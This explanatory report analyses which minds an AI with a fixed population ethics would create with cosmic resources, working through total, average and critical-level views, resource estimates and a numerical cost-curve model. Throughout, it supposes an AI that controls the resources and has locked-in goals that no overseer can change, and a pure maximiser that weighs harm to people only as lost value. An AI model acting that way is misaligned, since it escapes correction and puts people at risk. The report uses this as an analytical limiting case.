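# What an AI with a fixed population ethics would build with the resources of the cosmos

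## Population ethics as part of an AI's goals

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will ever live and who they will be. Ordinary examples include whether to have another child, how much to spend on slowing climate change, and whether to fund contraception in poor countries. The field's central tool is a *population axiology*, a ranking of outcomes as better or worse when the number and identity of those who live can differ. Philosophers have proposed many such rankings since the 1970s but have not agreed on one.

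An AI that controlled resources on a cosmic scale and could create minds might decide how many minds the universe will ever contain, which no parent or government can do. If its goals included a fixed ranking of possible populations, that ranking would determine whether the AI filled space with very many small minds, made a few enormous ones, improved the lives of people already alive, or created nobody.

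### Ranking outcomes that contain different people

Much of ethics assumes a fixed population. When the same people exist whatever one does, total and average welfare rank outcomes the same way, because the average is the total divided by a constant. When the number of people can change, the two rankings can differ, and a view about the fixed case doesn't settle which to use. Greaves's *Population axiology* describes each fixed-population theory as compatible with a family of variable-population theories.

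The rankings are based on *welfare levels*, which are numbers for how good a whole life is for the one who lives it. The *neutral level* is zero, the level of a life that is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. The online article *Population Ethics* compares World A, which has 100 people at level 10, with World B, which has 200 people at level 5. Here we also assume that the 100 people in A already exist and are among the 200 in B. The table shows how both worlds score on four views, where N is the number of lives, Q is the average welfare level, and α is a critical level, set here to 2.

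| View | When one outcome is better than another | Formula | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | The sum of welfare over all lives is greater | V = N × Q | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average | Welfare per life is greater | V = Q | 10 | 5 |
| Critical-level | The sum is greater after each life has α subtracted from its welfare | V = N × (Q − α) | 800 | 600 |
| Person-affecting (a simple version) | Only if it is better for someone | V = sum of welfare over those who exist in both outcomes | 1,000 | 500 |

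The total view ranks the two worlds equally, and the other three views rank A higher. If everyone in B were raised to 5.1, the total view would rank B higher, but the other three would still rank A higher.

The position of zero matters much more to some views than to others. Suppose the neutral level is three units higher than everyone thought. World A then has 100 people at 7 and World B has 200 at 2, so the totals are 700 and 400 and the tie disappears. The ranking by average stays the same. An AI with the total view therefore needs to know exactly where a life stops being worth living, because a small mistake, multiplied over trillions of lives, could reverse its choice of what to build.

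A common refinement, the *critical-range view*, replaces the single critical level with a band of levels. Adding a life inside the band makes the outcome neither better nor worse than before, but not equally good either. The outcomes can't be equally good, because then adding a person at level 1 would be exactly as good as adding the same person at level 2 (if both levels are in the band), and the second is plainly better.

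The other refinement concerns misery. Person-affecting views are meant to capture an idea that Jan Narveson expressed in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The formula in the table does this by leaving out anyone whose existence depends on the choice, so it gives no weight to a created life, whether of torment or bliss. Many who share Narveson's idea reject that result and hold the *procreation asymmetry*, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good.

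### The repugnant conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that it implies the *repugnant conclusion*, the claim that however large and excellent a population may be, some huge population of lives barely worth living would be better. If N people each have welfare Q, then for any welfare level ε above zero, a population of more than N × Q / ε people at that level has a greater total. For example, more than 100 trillion people at level 0.01 have a greater total than 10 billion people at level 100.

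Most people find this hard to accept. It means that enough lives barely worth living could outweigh any amount of art, love or understanding in a population. Defenders of the total view reply, according to *Population Ethics*, that our intuitions about very large numbers are poor, and that readers tend to picture a life barely worth living as bad when it is by definition slightly good.

Their stronger reply is that the conclusion is hard to avoid even without assuming the total view. If 100 people live at level 10, adding another 100 at level 8 without harming anyone seems no worse. Moving all 200 to level 9.1 then raises both the total and the average and makes everyone equal, so it seems better than the step before. It appears to follow that 200 people at 9.1 are better than 100 at 10. Repeating these steps often enough leads to an enormous population barely above zero. The argument has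 a gap, because "no worse" implies "at least as good" only if every pair of outcomes can be compared, and defenders of a critical range deny this. On their view, the excellent world and the huge, barely good one are incomparable. This avoids the repugnant conclusion but also gives up the judgment most people wanted to keep, that the excellent world is better.

This trade-off is hypothetical for humans, who cannot produce 100 trillion people and would probably lower total welfare by trying. An AI that creates minds on demand would actually have to make the trade-off.

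### From a ranking to an action

An axiology ranks outcomes, and most moral theories add further principles to determine what an agent may do. Greaves mentions side-constraints, which forbid certain acts even when they would produce the better outcome, and prerogatives, which permit people to give their own lives extra weight. So even if the total view is right that a happy child makes the world better, people may have no duty to have children. Mogensen (2023) likewise holds, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, that an axiology has some bearing on what we ought to do and that other considerations may too.

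An optimiser that only maximises value has nothing in between. It lists the available actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes with V, and takes the action with the highest score:

a* = argmax V(outcome of a)

An AI that maximizes V rejects an action that is slightly worse than the best one just as firmly as it rejects a catastrophic one. Killing, deceiving or displacing people counts against an action only to the extent that it lowers V. To add a constraint, the designers have to delete actions from the list of options or write a penalty into V, and a large enough gain can still outweigh a penalty. A person can accept the same ranking and regard the top-ranked world as "better, but not required", whereas the AI has to spend everything on producing that world. Critical-range views raise a further difficulty because they leave some outcomes incomparable, so there may be no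 top item for argmax to select. The AI then needs a default rule that is not part of the population ethics.

In tests on everyday dilemmas, current language models do not behave like pure maximisers. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) measured two components of utilitarian thinking separately. The models strongly rejected instrumental harm (hurting some people to help more) and strongly endorsed impartial beneficence (giving strangers' welfare equal weight). That combination matched neither the lay population nor the moral theories used for comparison. In Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 dilemmas by Benedict Brady, Claude models refused tasks rather than lie, while Grok carried out almost anything users asked for, according to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*. The first result looks like concern for overall good, limited by a reluctance to harm some people to achieve it. It is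 unknown whether that limit would hold in a system with far more power.

### How a ranking could get into an AI's goals

The most direct way to give an AI a population ethics is to write down V as its objective, either as a training reward or as a standing instruction, and have the system optimise it. The total view is dangerously convenient here because it fits on one line, but that formula presupposes a way to measure welfare, which is the difficult part.

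A model can also pick up a ranking from its training material without anyone writing it down. *Story Imprinting* (2026) demonstrates this fairly directly. The experimenters generated short stories in which one character argues a position in moral philosophy and another asks questions. Half the advocates prioritized safeguarding future generations, and half prioritized people alive today. Props such as an old Yale sweatshirt or a Wichita State cup showed whether each advocate came from an elite or a non-elite university. The experimenters then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such stories at a time and asked it 16 open questions about moral priorities.

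Unmodified GPT-4.1 gave future-focused answers 25.2% of the time. The rate was 27.5% when the stories assigned universities at random, 54.8% when the elite characters were future-focused, and 21.1% when they were present-focused. So making the future-focused characters elite, which no one would think of as moral instruction, doubled the rate.

A second test, on choices between fictional charities, is messier and perhaps more worrying. The random assignment alone raised the model's preference for the future-focused charity from 16.3% to 69.2%, although nothing in the design favoured the future. This shows that leanings close to population ethics can shift as a by-product of training. But caring about future generations is not the same as holding the total view, and the experiment used small sets of artificial stories. In related tests on a base model, mixing the stories with ordinary pretraining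 text substantially weakened the transfer.

Overseers may set rules instead, for example in a constitution, a document of principles that a developer wants its model to follow. A constitution can favour one view in population ethics without mentioning the subject. "Put living humans first" leans toward a person-affecting view, and "reduce suffering above all" leans toward a view on which creating no one is often best. An informal experiment, *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, gave models scenarios in which they had to prioritise human welfare, suffering reduction, or "cosmic norms, whatever they might be", and compared their answers with and without a constitution. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were strongly human-centred without one, so a model evidently has some default priorities before overseers write any rules.

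The last way an AI could acquire a population ethics is through its own moral reasoning. A developer who distrusts every written rule might ask the system to work out for itself what matters. There is some reason to expect this reasoning to favor the total view. Impossibility theorems show that no axiology can satisfy all our intuitions about population ethics, and Greaves observes that accepting the repugnant conclusion and its close relatives avoids the conflict in every one of these theorems. An AI that valued consistency over intuition could find the total view attractive for this reason, but one that treated strong intuitions as evidence could just as well reject it, so the outcome is not predictable.

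### What current models choose in population-ethics cases

As of October 2026, there seems to be no systematic measurement of language models' judgments about population size. The closest evidence is *Should we choose World Z over World A?*, a vote among six models on the website of the vendor Opper. World A held 10 billion people with extremely high quality of life, and World Z held 100 trillion whose lives were only marginally better than non-existence. The question was whether to create Z instead of A "to maximize the total sum of happiness in the universe". Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.6 voted yes. Perplexity Sonar Pro voted no, citing minimum quality thresholds.

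This is weak evidence about what the models value, because it comes from a single run in which the models could read one another's arguments and the question supplied the total view as the goal. Claude Opus 4.8 called World Z morally unattractive but chose it because the stated criterion seemed to require it. That choice is better evidence about the written-objective route than about the models' own ethics, since it shows that a system can apply a principle on request even if it finds the principle unattractive.

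The criterion did not require it. World Z has 10,000 times as many people as World A, so its total is larger only if a life there has more than one ten-thousandth of the welfare of a life in A. The question gave no welfare levels, but Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 still answered that any positive amount would be enough. They seem to have reproduced the usual answer to a famous thought experiment, which is a bad sign for any plan that relies on a model to apply an axiology correctly.

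In another exchange on the same site, models discussed what to do with a blank universe, and Opper recorded near-unanimous support for making many sentient life forms. GPT-5.4 preferred something like the present universe because it was a known quantity. Support for "many" life forms could reflect either the total view or a liking for variety, and none of the models had to weigh the number of lives against their quality.

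The more careful measurements do not test views on population ethics. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* builds its rankings from thousands of forced choices between pairs of people, companies or countries. The benchmark *MORU* has 201 questions on compassion for aliens, digital minds and vulnerable humans. It covers who counts, not how many there should be. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) varies the number of lives saved. For Qwen3.5 9B, it reports scores of +2.91 for saving 60 humans, +2.27 for saving two humans and +1.95 for saving 60 orcas. Saving a life adds nobody to the world, so the total and person-affecting views could agree on every item.

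### What the exercise assumes

To ask what an AI with a fixed axiology would build, we have to assume that it controls the resources and that no rival or overseer can interfere. For what it builds to last, we also have to assume goal lock-in, a state in which the agent in control will not change its goals and nobody can force it to.

The scenario also assumes that the AI can create minds that have welfare, and philosophers dispute what that requires. Many hold that moral status requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Mogensen lists others who think that consciousness without such feelings, or preferences without consciousness, may be enough. He also notes that some people expect easily copied digital minds to account for most of the value of the future, while others dismiss the idea as too speculative or outlandish. It is also unclear how to measure welfare.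 *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) tested models' stated preferences against their behaviour, but reports uncertainty about whether the tests measured welfare at all. An AI that was wrong about what welfare requires might fill galaxies with machinery that feels nothing and count the result as a great success.

The third assumption is that the AI pursues its goal exactly. The evidence from present systems mostly points against this. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) examined 48 combinations of model and type of trade-off, across seven models, and found coherent preferences in only four (8.3%). *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between the utilities that models' choices imply and what the models then do. The question remains open, though, because the Center for AI Safety dashboard builds on research that reported coherent value systems emerging in language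 models. A future system trained hard toward one objective might also be far more single-minded than a chat assistant. Exact pursuit is best treated as a limiting case that shows what each axiology implies when nothing else constrains it.

None of the four formulas includes the resources needed to create and run minds. An AI that acts on one of them has a finite *resource budget*, meaning all the matter and energy it can use for this purpose. It also faces a *resource curve*, which gives the resources one mind needs at each welfare level. Two AIs with the same axiology but different resource curves could build entirely different worlds.

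## The resource budget and the cost of making a mind

To decide what to build, an AI needs to know what it can build as well as how its axiology ranks outcomes. In *Optimum population size*, Greaves describes the search for the best number of people as optimising an objective given by the axiology within the limits of what is possible. Many axiologies would rank a quadrillion humans living in bliss on Earth near the top, but nobody can bring that about, so its rank doesn't affect what anyone should do.

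Resource limits also affect how alarming a ranking of populations is. Greaves distinguishes the repugnant conclusion, which covers every conceivable population, from a practical version, which says that for any achievable population there is a better achievable one in which no life is more than barely worth living. An axiology can imply the repugnant conclusion without implying the practical version, depending partly on the resource curve, or *cost curve*.

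The limits are hard to work out for humans. Very small societies are poor because nobody can specialise, very large ones suffer from crowding and pollution, and each new person both consumes goods and helps to produce them. Greaves also describes a simpler model in which the total amount of resources is fixed regardless of population, an assumption she calls unrealistic. It is less unrealistic for the AI, because stars shine however many minds exist, and the machines that collect the energy need not be the minds whose welfare the AI cares about.

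The fixed model leaves out investment. An AI could use its early energy to make minds or to reach more stars, which would give it more resources later. The resource budget is best understood as what remains for minds after the AI has used what it needs to expand.

### The pure population problem

In *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997) describe a planner who has an amount ω of a single resource and chooses how many people will live, n, and how much each of them gets, x. The planner can choose any pair for which n × x is no more than ω, and may also create nobody. With ω = 1,000, the options include 10 people with 100 units each and 500 people with 2 units each.

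Everyone gets the same share of resources, mostly because of diminishing returns rather than a moral assumption. If people all turn resources into welfare in the same way, and each extra unit helps them less than the one before, then moving a unit from someone rich to someone poor raises total welfare. So for any given number of people, equal shares produce the greatest total.

Blackorby and colleagues start from rules that pick one or more populations for each budget, and ask which of these rules could have come from a ranking. They require *efficiency*, meaning that the rule always uses all of the resource. The only other condition that matters is one they call *zero consistency*. If a rule picks the empty world at some budget, it must pick only the empty world at every smaller budget.

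To see why, take a rule that picks the empty world at a budget of 100 and five people with 10 units each at a budget of 50. The empty world was also possible at 50, so the five people must be at least as good. They are still possible at 100, where the empty world is best, so they must be tied for best there. But picking them would leave half the budget unused, which an efficient rule can't do. So no ranking can produce this rule. Apart from cases like this one, any efficient rule, however strange, fits some ranking.

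The second result in the paper uses a more demanding condition, *homogeneity*: if the budget grows by some factor, the chosen population grows by the same factor. A rule that picks 20 people with 50 units each at a budget of 1,000 must pick 40 people with 50 units each at a budget of 2,000. Blackorby and colleagues prove that an efficient rule satisfies both zero consistency and homogeneity exactly when it always picks the populations with the highest value of

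n × [g(U(x)) − g(α)]

for some choice of α and g. Here U(x) is the welfare of a person who gets x units, α is the critical level, and g is an increasing function that can give extra weight to people who are badly off. These are the critical-level views, in a slightly generalised form. The total view is the member of the family in which α is zero and g leaves welfare unchanged.

One half of the proof takes very little algebra. Efficiency means that n = ω / x, so the value of a population is

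ω × [g(U(x)) − g(α)] / x

The budget appears only as a multiplier of the whole expression, so the best x is the same for an AI with one planet as for an AI with a billion galaxies. The AI with more resources makes more of the same kind of mind. For the other half, Blackorby and colleagues take any rule that meets the conditions and construct an α and a g that produce it.

The theorem treats population as a continuous quantity, which allows half a person, although rounding hardly matters when there are trillions of people. It also assumes that if a rule is indifferent between several population sizes, those sizes form an unbroken interval. Finally, the rule must call for creating someone at some budget, because a rule of never creating anyone passes both tests trivially.

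How much we should rely on the result depends on whether homogeneity is reasonable. Blackorby and colleagues defend it by arguing that the resource represents the carrying capacity of the environment. That is a good reason if a second galaxy is a copy of the first. It is less convincing for someone who thinks variety matters, since new kinds of life may run out. It is also less convincing for someone who gives special weight to the people already on Earth, whose number doesn't double when the budget does. A rule that always creates exactly one person and gives that person everything satisfies zero consistency but fails homogeneity.

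The result is also about an AI's choices, which don't fully reveal its underlying ranking because different pairs of α and g can lead to the same choices. Someone who watched the AI pick populations at every possible budget couldn't work out its critical level without knowing g.

### From stars to minds

The best-known estimates of the budget are by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. He also assumes that advanced machinery could use the energy of each star to perform 10⁴² computational operations per second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10²⁵ human-like minds per star, or 10³⁸ in the supercluster at any one time. For readers who doubt that computers can have minds, he also calculates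 that the supercluster would hold 10²³ biological humans if 10¹⁰ lived around each star.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) extends the estimate to all the stars that space probes could reach, over the whole time those stars shine. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of one of its chapters, gives the result as at least 10⁸⁵ operations, equivalent to 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives, which implies 10²⁷ operations per life. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021) gives the corresponding estimate for biological humans as 10³⁵ lives. Newberry stresses that such figures estimate how many people could exist and don't predict how many will.

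Every step in the calculation is uncertain, starting with the number of stars. Bostrom thinks an advanced civilisation could colonise far more than the Virgo Supercluster, but he points out that the larger the region, the more likely it is that someone else will reach part of it first. Newberry's range runs from the 80 or so galaxies and dwarf galaxies of our Local Group to about 20 billion galaxies in the *affectable universe*, the region we could in principle influence, which shrinks as space expands. Reaching other galaxies depends on engineering that nobody has tried. Muehlhauser, in an interview with the researcher Anders Sandberg, quotes a paper in which Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong find that launching self-copying probes at distant galaxies is feasible, given assumptions such as improved automation.

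The usual proposal for collecting energy is a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star that captures most of its light. Newberry assumes that only 1% of a star's output goes to digital minds. An estimate based on starlight could be much too low, because stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, and feeding matter into black holes might release far more energy.

Bostrom takes his figure for computation, 10⁴² operations per second, from an unpublished manuscript about planet-sized computers. Newberry's method offers a check on it, because it doesn't count operations and instead assumes that a digital mind needs about as much power as a human brain, 20 watts. One per cent of the Sun's output is roughly 10²⁴ watts, enough for about 5 × 10²² minds. The Sun's whole output would support about 5 × 10²⁴, half the 10²⁵ that Bostrom's figure implies if each mind needs 10¹⁷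 operations per second. These two rough methods agree so closely because both assume machines about as energy-efficient as a brain. Bostrom's numbers imply computers that perform about 10¹⁶ operations per joule, and a brain that performs 10¹⁷ per second on 20 watts manages about half that.

Better computers would change the answer a great deal. The 2014 estimate assumes computers close to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Computers that avoid erasing information, or that wait until the universe is colder, could do more computation with the same energy. *Astronomical Waste* also mentions an entropy-based estimate that each century of delay in colonising the supercluster loses at least 10⁴⁶ potential lives, 100 million times Bostrom's own figure. He rejects it as a lower bound because no known technology comes close to using all that entropy productively.

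Some of the published arithmetic is also unreliable. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* equates 10⁷¹ operations with 10⁵⁴ years of subjective life, or 10¹⁷ operations per year. Ten years earlier, his *Astronomical Waste* put a brain at up to 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, 10⁷¹ operations would support only about 3 × 10⁴⁶ years, so he seems to have confused seconds with years. Newberry multiplies 2 × 10¹⁹ biological humans per star system by at least 10¹¹ stars in the Milky Way and reports 10²⁵, which is at least 100,000 times too small.

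Bostrom says that his argument needs only a huge number, so the exact figures don't matter. They may still matter to the AI. If its choices are homogeneous, a millionfold error in the budget changes only how many minds it makes. Otherwise, the error could change what kind of mind it makes.

The last step, from computation to minds, is the weakest for present purposes. It assumes that the right computation is enough for experience, which philosophers dispute. It also assumes what kind of minds to create, which the AI would have to decide. Bostrom takes a human-like mind with a life worth living and divides the available computation by what that mind needs. An AI choosing a population could make minds much smaller or larger than ours, with much better or worse lives, and each kind would need a different amount of computation. The 10⁵⁸ lives are therefore only one possible use of the 10⁸⁵ operations.

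### A model with a budget of one million

To compare axiologies we need definite numbers for both the budget and the cost curve. Let the cost of a mind at welfare level w be

C(w) = 100 + w²

and let the budget be 1,000,000 units. These numbers are an illustration. They don't come from any measurement, and the units could stand for joules, operations or anything else that runs out.

The fixed part, 100, covers whatever has to be running before an experience can be good or bad, such as memory and attention. A mind needs it even if its life is only just neutral. Similarly, a person in Greaves's fixed-resource model needs some consumption just to reach zero welfare.

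The rising part, w², means each improvement takes more resources than the last. Raising a mind from level 1 to level 2 takes 3 units of resources, and raising it from 99 to 100 takes 199. Beyond level 50, raising an existing mind's welfare by one unit takes more resources than the overhead of a new mind.

If all the minds are at the same level, the AI can afford the following populations:

| Welfare level of each mind | Cost per mind | Overhead as a share of cost | Number of minds |
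|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 99% | 9,900 |
| 5 | 125 | 80% | 8,000 |
| 10 | 200 | 50% | 5,000 |
| 20 | 500 | 20% | 2,000 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 1% | 99 |
| 999.95 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

This is a pure population problem in different notation. The share x is now the amount of resources used for a mind, and the welfare it produces is U(x) = √(x − 100) for any share of at least 100. The reason for equal shares still applies. Two minds at level 10 use 400 units, while one at level 5 and another at level 15 have the same total welfare but use 450.

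The model leaves out a lot, including the effects minds have on one another, the resources needed to design the first one, and the humans already alive. A mind at level −10 takes the same 200 units to make as a mind at level 10, although in reality misery might take more or fewer resources to produce than happiness. The small budget matters less than it might seem. A budget a trillion times larger would allow a trillion times as many minds at each level (apart from rounding), as well as single minds far above 999.95.

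### What is known about the real cost curve

Nobody has measured the resources a digital mind needs to produce a given amount of welfare, because no existing digital mind is known to have any. The fullest discussion is in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), which defines a *super-beneficiary* as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and lists nine ways digital minds might become one.

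Several of their points suggest a low overhead. A digital mind needs no housing, food or medicine, and its hardware will probably become much cheaper to run than a human body. Once one mind exists, software can copy it exactly, so further minds need only hardware, though an exact copy may not count as a further person. Much of a human brain may also be unnecessary. Large areas of it process detailed visual information, yet blind people seem just as aware as sighted people. Shulman and Bostrom add that many theories of consciousness, once they are specific enough to apply to computers, seem to imply that extremely simple systems are conscious. If one of those theories is right, the overhead could be close to zero.

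Other points concern how steeply the resources a mind needs rise with the pleasure it feels. Boredom and tolerance limit human pleasure because evolution shaped it to motivate behaviour, and an engineered mind could do without them. It might also have more intense pleasures than any human. An animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal or mating can gain it nearly as much, so natural selection favoured extreme pain more strongly than extreme pleasure. Designers could correct this imbalance, perhaps without adding hardware.

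On theories that equate well-being with getting what one wants, welfare could take almost no resources to produce. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, a preference that is already satisfied. Some versions of these theories exclude preferences that are unreasonable or that the mind itself doesn't endorse, but they argue that designers could probably meet such requirements too. Preference theories also make it hard to compare welfare between minds. A standard utility function represents how strongly an agent wants one thing compared with another, and multiplying all its values by ten changes none of the agent's choices. To say that one mind is at level 10 and another at level 20, we need some further way to put them on a common scale.

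*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper seems to confuse being a super-beneficiary, which by definition means being an individual that gets a lot of welfare from its resources, with fast copying, which only makes such individuals numerous. The objection is fair, and the numerical model shows the difference. Cutting the overhead from 100 to 10 reduces the resources needed for a mind at level 10 from 200 to 110, and so does cutting the rising part to a tenth of its size, 0.1w². At level 1, however, the budget allows about 90,900 minds after the first change and 9,990 after the second. At level 30 it allows 1,098 and 5,263.

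The square in w² is the most doubtful part of the formula. Greaves calls diminishing returns a standard and generally reasonable assumption, but the usual evidence for it comes from humans. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom notes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with much less money. He argues that returns may diminish less sharply for someone who can use resources to live longer and think better.

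Shulman and Bostrom's discussion of speed supports the same conclusion. Digital minds might think thousands or even millions of times faster than humans, and at first twice the speed would need roughly twice the hardware. If a mind used the extra speed to live through twice as much subjective time at the same quality, its lifetime welfare would double for about twice the running cost. This suggests that cost rises in proportion to welfare rather than with its square. Costs would rise faster only as the hardware approached the limits of technology.

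Shulman and Bostrom also consider minds of different sizes, from insect-like minds to vast ones with more computing power than today's entire human population. They ask whether welfare grows more slowly or more quickly than the resources needed to produce it as minds get larger. If it grows more slowly, the smallest minds produce the most welfare per unit of resources, and if it grows more quickly, the largest do. They leave the question open, but think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient, unless there is a threshold near our level or the idea of well-being is tied to human experience. The formula 100 + w² builds in an answer by assuming that very small minds use nearly all their resources on overhead and that very large ones need steeply more resources for each further gain in welfare.

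## The total view: how large the minds would be

An AI with the total view tries to produce the most total welfare it can from a fixed amount of resources. It should therefore use all of them on the kind of mind that yields the most welfare per unit of resources. The total view doesn't inherently favor any size of mind, so whether these minds are tiny or enormous depends on how the resources a mind needs increase with its welfare.

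### Welfare per unit of resources

In the model, a mind at level w takes 100 + w² units, so a budget of 1,000,000 units pays for 1,000,000 / (100 + w²) minds. Multiplying that number by w gives the total:

V(w) = 1,000,000 × w / (100 + w²)

The slope of this function has the same sign as 100 − w², so the total rises until w = 10 and falls afterwards. At level 10, each mind takes 200 units, the budget is enough for 5,000 minds, and total welfare is 50,000.

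| Welfare level | Number of minds | Total welfare | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 20% |
| 5 | 8,000 | 40,000 | 80% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 80% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 60% |
| 100 | 99 | 9,900 | 20% |
| 999.95 | 1 | 1,000 | 2% |

At level 10, a new mind takes 20 units of resources for each unit of welfare it adds. Making an existing mind slightly happier also takes 20 units per unit of welfare. Below level 10 it is cheaper to improve the minds that exist, and above level 10 it is cheaper to make another one. For any smooth cost curve with an optimum of this kind, the two prices are equal there:

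C(w) / w = C′(w)

where C′(w) is the rate at which the cost rises as the mind gets happier.

In the table, a population at level w has the same total as one at level 100/w, apart from rounding. Discussions of the total view tend to leave out this symmetry. The AI is indifferent between 9,900 barely happy minds at level 1 and 99 minds at level 100, and it rejects both because each produces only a fifth of the total that the budget allows. Nearly all the budget goes to overhead at level 1 and to resource-intensive improvements at level 100.

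The AI can be somewhat wrong about how many resources a mind needs at each level of welfare without losing much by its own standard. If it aims at half or twice the best level, it still gets 80% of the maximum total welfare. The same error would matter far more to someone who cared whether there were 8,000 modest lives or 2,000 much better ones.

### When space fills with barely happy minds

The result changes completely with the cost curve, even though the budget and the axiology stay the same.

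| Cost of a mind | Best welfare level | Number of minds | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 + w² | 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 + w² | 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| w² | None: lower is always better | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| 100 + w^1.5 | 34.2 | 3,333 | About 114,000 |
| 100 + w | 999,900 | 1 | 999,900 |
| w | Any | Any | 1,000,000 |

Cutting the overhead from 100 to 1 gives a hundred times as many minds, each with a tenth of the welfare. With no overhead at all, the AI can always increase total welfare by making the minds smaller, so there is no best population. At a welfare level of 0.1 it can support 100 million minds with a total of 10 million, and at 0.01 it can support 10 billion with a total of 100 million. This is the practical version of the repugnant conclusion. Real hardware would presumably set a limit, since a mind can't be smaller than the smallest physical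 system that feels anything.

The cost curve 100 + w has the opposite effect. If the AI makes n minds, their total welfare is 1,000,000 − 100n, however it is divided among them. Each mind after the first requires another 100 units of overhead that could have gone to the first mind's welfare, so the AI makes one very large mind. If the overhead is removed as well, the AI has no reason to prefer one mind at level 1,000,000 to a million minds at level 1.

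Between these cases, if a mind with welfare w needs F + w^p units of resources, where F is the overhead and p is greater than 1, the best mind uses F × p / (p − 1) units in total. When p is 2, half of that is overhead. When p is 1.1, the best mind uses eleven times the overhead, and the AI makes 909 minds, each with a welfare of about 534. The minds get larger as the resources they need come closer to rising in proportion to welfare.

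So "space tiled with minimal happy minds" follows from the total view only if a barely happy mind takes almost no resources to run and making it happier soon takes a lot. Greaves considers the assumptions behind the practical repugnant conclusion unrealistic for human societies, which seems right, since a human needs food and shelter before life is neutral. Software is less clear, because its overhead could be close to zero if very simple programs are conscious. But if welfare grows in proportion to hardware, any overhead at all makes large minds the more efficient choice.

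The real curve may also have several low points, perhaps one for insect-sized minds and another for minds larger than any human's. The AI would then put everything into whichever size needed fewer resources to produce the same welfare. If that took 20.1 units of resources in the small minds and 20 in the large ones, the AI would make no small minds. A difference of half a per cent, well below what anyone could measure today, could determine which minds fill the reachable universe.

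### Dasgupta's Genesis Problem

Economists derived the same condition for human populations. Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist who has written on optimum population since 1969, poses what he calls the *Genesis Problem*, in which an outside observer creates a world from nothing and decides how many people to put in it. Maskin, in *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta’s Birth and Death*, explains that the observer maximises the number of people times the welfare each gets from an equal share of what they jointly produce. Adding people increases the population but, once resources are tight, reduces each person's welfare.

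The solution is the *Sidgwick–Meade rule*, which takes its name from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick and the economist James Meade. The observer should keep adding people until the welfare of one more person equals the welfare that everyone else loses by making room. A newcomer who works makes up for part of that loss. If c is what each person consumes, U(c) the welfare it gives them and m the extra output from one more worker, the rule is

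U(c) = U′(c) × (c − m)

Our AI has a fixed budget, so m is zero and the rule becomes U(c) = c × U′(c), which is the condition from the model in different notation. When 5,000 minds have 200 units each, a newcomer takes 200 units from the others. Each unit is worth 0.05 of welfare to them, so together they lose 10, the same amount the newcomer gains.

The rule gives a population size only when combined with further facts, and the size can be extremely sensitive to them. In one example, Greaves combines the constants of the welfare and production functions into a single number. As that number rises from 11 to 6,300, the optimum population rises from 5,000 to about 500 trillion.

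In *Birth and Death*, Dasgupta points out that the optimum living standard is lower when the welfare function is more concave, meaning that the value of each further unit of consumption falls off more sharply. Economists use a more concave function to represent stronger aversion to risk and inequality. In the limit, the optimum falls to what Sidgwick called the "hedonistic zero", the point at which life is neutral. Once people are a little above zero, more consumption hardly helps them, and the same resources could support additional people.

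Greaves makes this more precise with the isoelastic function, a standard form in economics whose single parameter, η, sets how concave it is. The best consumption level is η^(1/(η−1)) times the neutral one, which is roughly 1.5 to 2.25 times for plausible values of η, between 1.5 and 4. This report's model gives a similar answer, since the best mind uses 200 units and a neutral one uses 100. Greaves says her result would be counterintuitive to someone who expects an ideal population to live at many times the neutral consumption level, but she doubts that we have that intuition.

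People whose living standard is close to neutral can still have lives well above neutral. When η is above 1, the isoelastic function has a ceiling, a welfare level that no amount of consumption can exceed. At the optimum, each person's welfare is 1 − 1/η of that ceiling, which is half when η is 2 and three-quarters when η is 4. As the function gets more concave, their consumption approaches the neutral level while their welfare approaches the ceiling. Maskin describes people at Dasgupta's optimum as leading good lives, "but barely". With a sharply concave isoelastic function, that can be true only if the ceiling is also low, so that nobody could live much better however much they consumed. This is less disturbing than Parfit's picture, in which maximizing total welfare means giving up excellent lives that were possible.

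Dasgupta replies to Parfit that if we have put zero in the right place, we should accept that any life above it is good. Maskin finds the logic unassailable but adds that an observer who thought like a parent would want really good lives for his children and might refuse to create any below some threshold.

Maskin's other doubt matters more for an AI. He questions the two usual reasons for assuming a concave welfare function. The first is aversion to inequality, but that concerns how we combine different people's welfare, and in the Genesis Problem we simply add it up. The second is aversion to risk, but the problem involves no uncertainty, and a person's attitude to gambles may not measure how well their life goes. If he is right, evidence about how humans insure themselves is no guide to how much welfare an AI could get from a joule. Welfare might still be concave in resources, but the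 reason would have to be facts about minds and hardware.

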